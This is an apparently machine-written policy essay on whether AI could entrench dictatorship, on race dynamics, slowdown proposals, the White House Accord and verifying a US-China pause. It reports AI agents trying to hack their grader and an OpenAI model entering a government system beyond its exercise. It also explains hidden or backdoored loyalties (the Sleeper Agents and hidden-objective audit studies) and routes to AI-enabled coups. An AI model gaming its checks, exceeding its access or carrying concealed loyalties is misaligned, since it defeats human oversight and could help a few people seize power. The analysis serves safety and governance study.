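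Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can keep a limit on its AI despite competition, at least for a while. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It also gained some customers, and Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. But the limit applied only to Claude, so it could not protect Americans from surveillance that used another company's model. A law against the same uses would bind every supplier and the government.

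In July Senator Elizabeth Warren, a member of the Armed Services Committee, wrote to AI companies asking for more information about their terms. She was concerned that "all lawful" use could include mass surveillance of Americans (Warren, 2026). There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used these companies' models for that purpose, but if it did so on a classified network, the public might not find out.

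## Whether AI could make a dictatorship permanent

Laws and contracts limit surveillance only while somebody can enforce them against the government. Some researchers fear that AI could permanently free a ruler from such limits. They call the worst outcome *stable totalitarianism*, a regime that demands complete obedience from everyone and lasts for centuries or millennia. *Lock-in* is a broader term for a regime or set of values becoming extremely hard to change. The argument that AI could cause either one relies on claims about why past dictatorships ended and on guesses about AI that doesn't exist yet.

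### Why dictatorships have ended

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, attributes the fall of past totalitarian regimes to foreign competition, internal resistance and failed successions. It helps to divide internal resistance into revolts and defections, and to add economic failure as another cause.

| Cause | Example | How AI might remove it |
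|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died | AI keeps enforcing the dead ruler's goals |
| Revolt | Romanians overthrew Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989 | Surveillance finds the organisers before a crowd forms |
| Defecting soldiers and officials | Part of the Philippine army abandoned Ferdinand Marcos in 1986 | Machines replace the people who might refuse orders |
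| Foreign defeat | Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in 1979 | Better weapons deter or defeat rivals |
| Economic failure | The Soviet economy stagnated before the state collapsed in 1991 | AI does work and research that a frightened population does badly |

These causes overlap. Ceaușescu, for example, fell because the army changed sides once the crowds were in the streets. Coups have removed far more dictators than uprisings have, so machines that replace soldiers could do more to keep a dictator in power than surveillance of protesters.

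Removing some of the causes would make a dictatorship last longer, but not forever. Suppose each of the five causes gives a regime a 0.4% chance of falling in any year, about 2% in total. The regime then has an even chance of lasting about 35 years. If AI completely removes four of the causes, that rises to about 173 years. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the total would have to be below 0.07% a year. These percentages are made up, but they illustrate why a ruler who wants to rule forever has to eliminate nearly every cause almost completely.

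### Succession, and goals that never change

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession is the weak point of totalitarian regimes. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he asked whether such regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world had been lucky. In extracts posted on Econlib (2005), he argued that a regime lasts only if its next leaders are believers. But if it has freer neighbours, it must either expose those future leaders to foreign ideas, which can destroy their faith, or fall behind. He therefore considers anything that solves the succession problem the great technological danger, and movement towards world government the great political one.

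AI could ease this dilemma even without replacing the ruler. If AI does a regime's research, the regime has less need to send its brightest young people abroad.

The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that when dictators died in office between 1946 and 2014, their regimes survived in about nine out of ten cases. This is compatible with Caplan's argument, because the Communist parties of Stalin and Mao also stayed in power after the two leaders died, but their successors changed how the parties ruled. Lock-in would prevent that kind of change.

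*AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, presents the most detailed case that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. It argues that an institution run by AGI could preserve a complicated set of goals and pursue them for millions of years.

The first step is to store the goals without errors, which computers already do well. Suppose a stored digit has a 1% chance of flipping in some period. If the institution keeps three copies and trusts the majority, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 0.03%. With five copies, it is about 0.001%. The institution then repairs any damaged copy and repeats the check each period. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far apart.

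The interpretation of a regime's original goals could also change, just as judges can change what a constitution means without altering its text. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest preserving minds that understood the original goals, such as AI systems, and consulting fresh copies when a new situation arises. Other AI systems would then enforce the answer and watch each other for signs of drift.

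The argument depends on two conditions. The institution would need to begin with enough economic and military power to defeat any challenger, which in the report's scenario comes from a coalition of most of the world's great powers. Its founders would also need to know how to make AI reliably pursue the goals they intend, because exact copying also preserves mistakes, including an AI's misunderstanding of what the ruler wanted.

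Today's AI falls well short of the second condition. The agents that attacked Hugging Face this summer also tried to hack the system grading them. Agents like these might overthrow a ruler who gave them control of the army, but they would have no particular reason to return power to the people.

### Three ways to seize power with AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could help start a dictatorship by letting a very small group take over even an established democracy.

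Coups have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but lawmakers got inside and voted to end it within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it credited the quick end of martial law to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Machines built to obey the president might have carried out those orders in full.

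Davidson and his co-authors describe three routes to such a takeover:

- A head of state or company replaces people with AI that obeys the leader personally instead of the law or the institution.
- Somebody gives AI systems hidden loyalties. The systems appear to serve everyone, but they will help the plotters when the time comes. If AI then helps to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to every later model, including those the army buys.
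- A few people get exclusive access to the strongest AI. A huge number of copies could then plan, hack and design weapons for them, while everyone else has only weaker systems.

A plotter could combine these routes. For example, a company's chief executive might use exclusive access to build a secret loyalty into models that the government later puts in charge of its weapons.

The plotters might still betray each other. Engineers would have to train the loyalty into the model, and others would have to guard its weights or keep quiet about strange results. Any of them could leak the plan or decide someone else should be in charge. This is a strong objection today, when no government has enough armed machines to hold a capital city without human soldiers. It gets weaker as AI takes over more of the engineering, because fewer people would need to know about the plan.

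### States that no longer need their citizens

People could also lose their power without anyone plotting to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens largely because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and staff the government. The need for educated workers pushed some autocracies to invest in schools and the rule of law, which the paper says helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies.

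If AI does most of the work, it will also produce most of the tax revenue. The government then has less reason to keep people healthy, educated or content, and it loses less by taking away their rights. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to write laws that few people could understand. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder version *relative disempowerment*, in which people may live well but have little influence. In *absolute disempowerment*, the state no longer serves human interests at all.

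Their main real-world comparison is with *rentier states*, which fund themselves from sources such as oil instead of taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and spend heavily on their citizens. But both countries still fit relative disempowerment, because their citizens receive benefits but have little say over who rules.

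Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found in 2011 that dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian.

Pensioners are another counterexample. They do little paid work and rarely fight in wars, yet democracies treat them generously, partly because they vote. Kulveit and his co-authors could reply that a vote matters only if officials count it and soldiers accept the result. If machines replace those officials and soldiers, whether a vote matters will depend on who controls the machines.

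*Position* recommends taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Norway's experience supports acting early. But the tax would not restore people's bargaining power, and *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that the state gains economic leverage over people who depend on its payments.

### What a race adds

Competition between states gives each a reason to put AI in charge of more of its army and administration, since a government that waits for slower human decisions may fall behind. Checking a military AI for hidden loyalties takes time, so a race creates pressure to skip it. The Pentagon's demand that suppliers allow "all lawful uses" of their models gives little protection against a leader who can change the law or ignore the courts.

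Secrecy makes exclusive access more likely. Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly holding back powerful models, and if a small group planned to misuse one, people outside the company would have little idea what the model could do.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead lets the winner take more precautions against an accident. But a larger lead also gives a few people sole control of the strongest AI for longer. The 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic wants for the United States could therefore reduce the risk of an accident while increasing the risk of dictatorship, unless several American companies shared the lead or the law limited what each could do.

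Open-weight models work against this concentration. The best Chinese one is about three months behind the frontier, so a group that tried to seize power would face opponents with fairly similar AI. But those opponents might have far fewer chips, and a three-month lag could mean a much larger gap in ability if AI speeds up its own development.

Open models can also help a dictator who has no hope of winning the race. 80,000 Hours points out that a government could buy, copy or steal the technology after someone else invents it, and use it to entrench itself at home. The spread of AI might therefore make a world dictatorship less likely but permanent dictatorships in individual countries more likely.

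Rival states can stop a dictatorship from controlling the world and still be unable to bring it down. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 next to a richer and freer neighbour, and North Korea's nuclear weapons now make an invasion extremely dangerous.

### How likely researchers think it is

80,000 Hours multiplies three guesses about roughly the next century:

- a 25% chance that technology makes permanent entrenchment possible
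- a 25% chance that, if so, a leader or group tries it
- a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds

The result is about 0.3%, but small changes in the guesses make a big difference. If the first two were 50% and the third 20%, it would be 5%.

The last guess also requires the regime to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals, so the calculation seems to leave out a dictatorship that lasts forever in one country without dominating others. Yet 80,000 Hours thinks a totalitarian takeover of one great power may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. The chance of that could be well above 0.3%.

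Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He based this on judgment rather than a model. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall and 25% if it falls to one. If those were the only two possibilities, his overall 5% would imply about a 20% chance that the world unites under one government.

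Caplan made this estimate long before modern AI, and he was thinking partly of genetic screening for personality. He thought cheap and accurate screening would raise the chance to 10% if governments regulated it heavily, but lower it to 3% if parents were free to choose. He was not very alarmed, writing on Econlib (2008) that he had "never lost a night's sleep" over the possibility that campaigns against global risks would end in totalitarianism.

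A third estimate covers the chance of someone seizing power, but not how long the dictatorship would last. In 2025, members of the AI Futures Project guessed that, assuming AI itself doesn't take over, there is a 2% to 20% chance that a company's chief executive will use AI to become a dictator.

These figures describe different events, so averaging them would be a mistake. Nobody has a record of successful forecasts over a thousand years, and someone in 1026 could hardly have imagined today's governments. The estimates are most useful for showing the disagreements behind them. Caplan's depends mainly on whether separate countries survive, while 80,000 Hours' depends on whether a would-be dictator could overcome everyone else's resistance.

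### Safeguards against a seizure of power

The simplest proposal is to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, as a soldier might. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, its January 2026 document on how the model should behave, tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Davidson and his co-authors want similar rules for AI that governments and armies use.

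An AI's refusal to help with a coup protects the public only if the plotters can't remove or get around it. Whoever controls the model's weights can retrain it, and plotters could split the plan into tasks that each look harmless. The model may also be unable to determine who is in the right. If a president and a parliament each accuse the other of a coup, an AI's refusal to obey one of them in effect helps the other.

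Audits could help find hidden loyalties. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. An outside auditor therefore probably needs much more access than a customer has.

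A loyalty that appears only after a secret signal would be harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and an auditor who never told the models it was 2024 would not have seen it.

Shared control makes it harder for one person to misuse an AI system. Suppose a dangerous instruction needs approval from three of five officials, and each has an independent 10% chance of joining a plot. The chance that at least three would join is about 0.9%, compared with 10% if one official had sole control. The benefit mostly disappears if the same leader appoints all five. Armies could also buy AI from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's system would not affect every weapon. Developers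 could give legislatures and courts access to systems as strong as the executive's.

These measures all take time or money, so countries in a race may want to know that their rivals are adopting them too. That could require international monitoring, which 80,000 Hours supports cautiously because a totalitarian government might capture the institution responsible. Caplan warns that uniting the world against a catastrophe could be more dangerous than the catastrophe. By his estimates, though, the danger comes mainly from having fewer independent countries. A treaty that lets governments inspect each other's data centres would not reduce the number of countries, while a world agency with its own army would be much closer to what he fears.

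## Winning the race or slowing it

People who fear a permanent dictatorship disagree about the AI race. Some want democracies to win it so that no authoritarian government has the best AI. Others think racing makes an accident or a seizure of power more likely, and they want governments to slow down together. Since September 2026 the heads of several leading American companies have said that development should slow, and the US and China have started to discuss AI risks. Neither the companies nor the governments have agreed on a limit to the pace of development.

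### The case for staying ahead

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that declining to build powerful AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. After a summit in Paris in February 2025, Anthropic had compared the AI it expected within a few years to a new country full of highly intelligent people. If the comparison is right, a government with exclusive control of such AI might quickly gain better weapons, spies and propaganda than anyone else, and its rivals' courts and elections could not restrain it.

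Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that a lead would also make AI safer. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), he wrote that a healthy lead "gives us room to maneuver", because the US could give up part of it to get safety right. A country 12 months ahead could spend nine months on safety and still finish first. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model also gives up part of its lead for safety.

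The American lead is only about three months on public models, though, and the companies that share it are racing each other. If Anthropic stopped for two months to do safety work, OpenAI might overtake it even if no Chinese company did. To use the lead for safety work, the government would have to slow every American developer at once, which the Trump administration has refused to do.

### Weighing dominance against catastrophe

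The dispute is partly about probabilities and partly about values. Suppose that racing cuts the chance of authoritarian dominance from 30% to 10% but raises the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 15%. Let a catastrophe count as a harm of 1 and authoritarian dominance as a harm of 0.5. The expected harm is then the same either way:

- Slowing down alone: 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.20
- Racing: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.20

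Someone should race if they think dominance is more than half as bad as catastrophe, and slow down if they think it is less bad than that. A regime that lasts forever might be nearly as bad as extinction, while one that falls after 40 years would be much less bad. The choice therefore depends heavily on the earlier question of whether AI could make a dictatorship permanent.

These numbers are invented, and each side would change them. Aschenbrenner would presumably say that a winner with a large lead can slow down near the end. If slowing down kept the chance of catastrophe to 8%, racing would have an expected harm of only 0.13. A critic could reply that racing also helps a small group seize power inside a democracy. If racing raised the chance of such a takeover by 5 percentage points, it would reduce the total chance of dictatorship by 15 points instead of 20. Racing would then make sense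 only if dictatorship were at least two-thirds as bad as catastrophe.

The comparison also leaves out a slowdown that both sides honor. Suppose an agreement to slow down carried a 15% chance of dominance and a 5% chance of catastrophe, for an expected harm of 0.125. If the rival cheated, the chances would be 40% and 10%, for an expected harm of 0.30. The agreement would then be better than racing if it had more than about a 57% chance of holding. The two countries would need some way to check each other's compliance, but they wouldn't need complete trust.

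### Why racing might defeat itself

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. Advocates of a race assume that the first state to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If they are right, a government that expects to lose has a strong reason to attack before its rival finishes. The winner might also lose control of its AI. If it kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to end democracy at home.

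Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too, as in the stag hunt described earlier. Their argument is stronger against people who expect superintelligence to be decisive than against people who expect AI to bring large but ordinary advantages, because no government would start a war over ordinary advantages. It also depends on leaders taking loss of control seriously, but Trump called AI risks a hoax in September.

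Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of attack could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", a deterrent modelled on mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and knowing this should deter every state from trying. The rivals might start by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training, then move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb its data centres.

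Sabotage would be a stronger threat than the one in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where a firm can only respond to a rival's sprint by racing too. But it would be much harder to carry out in time. An algorithmic breakthrough, unlike a missile launch, may leave no visible sign, and by the time a rival noticed, the developer might have copied its model to other data centres. There is no obvious point at which ordinary progress becomes a bid for dominance, so a government could attack too late or start a war over a false alarm. Regular inspections would make both mistakes less likely, so even this kind of deterrence would work better with an agreement.

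### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major lab paused, and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, started xAI the same year. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, but Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* describes the company as offering few specifics.

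Amodei's September essay has a more definite plan, with three steps that governments and companies could take in any order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team from outside the company ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.
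2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' help.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. For the global step, he described agreements of increasing difficulty, according to the Associated Press story *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

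Amodei argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. One weakness of the comparison is that a country slightly behind in self-improving AI might fall further behind every month, whereas a country with slightly fewer missiles than its rival can still deter an attack. A speed limit would therefore have to apply to both countries from the beginning.

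### Who agreed and who objected

Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Such agreement was unusual for three companies that compete for the same customers and engineers, but they gave up little by agreeing. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic had not slowed its work.

Trump objected because he thought a slowdown would help China, and his former AI adviser David Sacks because he thought it would help Anthropic. "Stop pretending the motive for slowdown is purely altruistic," Sacks wrote, and called the proposal regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Sacks with approval and points out that Amodei published the essay a day after news of Anthropic's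 plan to raise $100 billion from investors. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the leading companies wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for everyone else.

Karpf, who wants more regulation, raises the same suspicion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He believes Amodei is sincere but thinks every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which was already winning the race. He also doubts that embedded evaluators can be independent. Banks accept supervisors because the law requires them to and regulators can fine them. An evaluator who works at Anthropic's offices for a fraction of an Anthropic salary may eventually want a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

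A speed limit would probably help whichever company is ahead when the limit begins, because its competitors would find it harder to catch up. But a leader that expects AI to improve itself would also give up a chance to pull much further ahead. Anthropic's commercial interest is therefore a reason to examine the details of the idea, not to reject it. Government-appointed evaluators with the power to delay a release would answer much of Karpf's objection. Amodei has asked governments to require evaluators at other companies, so he isn't relying only on voluntary promises.

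Only the evaluators have made clear progress since September. Six people from METR now have broad access inside Anthropic, which has meanwhile released Claude Fable 5.2. The companies' next step would be to agree on a common pace of development, which could be illegal.

### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If three carmakers agreed to delay their better models for a year, customers would have to buy worse cars, and a court would probably see the agreement as a way to avoid competing. An agreement between AI companies to delay stronger models looks similar.

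A good motive might not make such an agreement legal. In the 1970s a professional society forbade its engineers to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Courts have reason to be suspicious, because rivals that coordinate on safety can also agree to do less safety work. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled the case.

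On September 18 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company that now includes xAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The claim looks weak because the Supreme Court decided in 2007 that such a case needs facts that suggest an actual agreement, beyond similar behaviour by competitors. Praising a rival's essay falls short of promising to follow it. But a private meeting to set a common speed would supply the evidence that the subscribers lack, so the lawsuit could discourage the talks that a slowdown needs.

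Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said companies didn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. Both could be right, because a company can invite evaluators or lengthen its tests without consulting a competitor, while a shared limit on research carries much more antitrust risk. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance calls for weighing the benefits of some joint research and standard-setting against the harms, and argues that regulators should distinguish safety standards and limits on research speed from agreements on prices or output. But Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it can't show that customers would gain.

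Congress could remove most of the antitrust problem by setting the limit itself. Companies that obey a law aren't conspiring, and antitrust law protects competitors that lobby together for one. A legal limit would also bind companies that never wanted to slow down. So far, the White House has preferred voluntary commitments.

### The White House Accord

Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, including today's chatbots. Each company promised four layers of control:

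- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may raise antitrust concerns. The Accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed, and companies don't have to publish the audit results. It also lets each company decide how much computing power to give safety research, as *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out. The signatories left open the possibility of making the commitments law later.

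On December 3 the White House announced deadlines for the six companies, which agreed to form their safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. Evidence from car inspections suggests that auditors competing for clients may be lenient, since stations that depended on drivers for business passed more cars when they had more rivals.

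Gan thinks the Accord will not slow the race. In the takeoff model described earlier, a lab speeds up because a head start improves its chance of winning the commercial prize and because other labs bear much of the added risk. Audits don't change either of these reasons. If audits persuaded labs to give more computing power to safety, the labs would offset part of the benefit by racing harder.

Better safety research has a similar effect in the model. If the research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would speed up, so the chance would fall only to 66%. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but wouldn't change the labs' incentive to speed up. The audits would still do some good, since the risk falls in each of these cases.

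The Accord could slow companies down if an auditor found a dangerous fault and a board delayed the AI model until engineers fixed it. Gan doesn't model how well audits work, so the result can't rule this out. But the Accord doesn't require a company to stop after a bad audit, and if a board did delay a model, its rivals would still go ahead. The pressure would be lower if those rivals, including the ones in China, faced the same rule.

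### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The US and China held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi made the dialogue official and agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Both governments planned another exchange in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs but that analysts thought the small steps worthwhile.

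It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had expected a dialogue in Shenzhen to cover ways of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met there on November 19, but neither government appears to have announced separate talks. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum".

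Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is broader than the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, because a person who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets would count as "involved". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

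The incident channel has the same problem. An AI model can easily cross a border by accident. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for an American attack, and a quick warning could prevent that mistake.

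EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they must report, or what should happen after an alert. Staffing matters because a hotline works only if someone answers. China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. The governments also depend on companies to tell them about accidents, and a company may need days to work out what its agents did.

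Regular use of the channel could still build trust, since each accurate warning would give the other side some reason to believe the next one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, low trust keeps firms racing. But a warning covers something that has already gone wrong, so it doesn't reveal whether either country is secretly training a stronger model. The two governments may also disagree about who should run anything more ambitious, because China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

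### How countries could verify a slowdown

Verification would have to show how many AI chips each country has, where they are, and what people use them for. Under Plan A, proposed by the AI Futures Project, the US and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, then pause development from 2035 to 2040. Each would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Training would take place only in those data centres, and each country would open its research to the other.

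Parts of such a system exist, mostly in forms that one country or company controls:

| What inspectors need to know | How they could find out | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips a country has | Manufacturers' records, serial numbers and physical counts | Sales and export records, but no joint count |
| Where the chips are | Declarations, satellite images, electricity use and location software | Satellites can spot large data centres, and Nvidia has developed optional location software |
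| What the chips are doing | Secure logs and checks inside data centres | Research proposals, but no system that both countries accept |
| Whether researchers are hiding progress | Interviews, whistleblowers and embedded evaluators | METR's access at Anthropic, but no inspectors in the other country's labs |

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. It is much harder to tell what the chips inside are doing. A company uses similar chips to answer customers' questions and to train its next model, and much modern training can look like ordinary use because the model attempts problems and learns from its attempts. Anthropic manages its computing power as a single pool and doesn't assess it by individual task, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. An auditor checking how much of it went to making models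 more capable would need records that the company apparently doesn't keep.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how an AI model was trained. Chips would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training, including the data and saved copies of the model. Inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen parts of the training and check whether the results matched the fingerprints. This could expose a false record without repeating months of work. But the chips would have to resist tampering by a government, and inspectors would still have to find every large group of chips.

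A pause would probably be easier to check than Amodei's speed limit. During a pause, any large training run to make a model more capable would break the rules. Under a speed limit, inspectors would have to decide whether permitted research was going too fast, and a good idea can speed up progress without more chips. Safety research makes this even harder to judge, since a method for making a model more reliable may also make it more capable. Governments could instead limit something easier to measure, such as the size of the largest training run, but companies would look for ways to make progress that didn't count towards the limit.

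Inspectors wouldn't have to catch every violation. In the example from Gan's study of agreements, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to a country, a secret breakout that succeeds is worth 3.2, and a return to open racing is worth 1.0. If inspectors have a chance p of catching the breakout in time, cheating is worth:

1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p)

This equals 2.5 when p is about 32%, so cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection is higher than that. But a country that cheated anyway, perhaps because its leaders misjudged the odds, would succeed about two times in three. By the model's formulas, raising the chance of detection to 90% would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times as much as either country would be willing to pay for in the example.

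The amount of monitoring needed also depends on the balance of computing power. If the follower had as many chips as the leader, it could catch up in secret in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In this model, the American advantage in chips makes an agreement easier to enforce. That gives Washington an argument for keeping export controls until an agreement is signed, though Beijing could reasonably see the same advantage as a reason not to sign.

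The countries could also agree to do safety research during the pause and let inspectors check it. In Gan's example, if the follower matches the leader's safety research, the agreement can last 25.5 months instead of 18.9, because the pause becomes safer and both countries have more to lose by ending it. Plan A's pause would last five years, so the countries would probably also need cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips.
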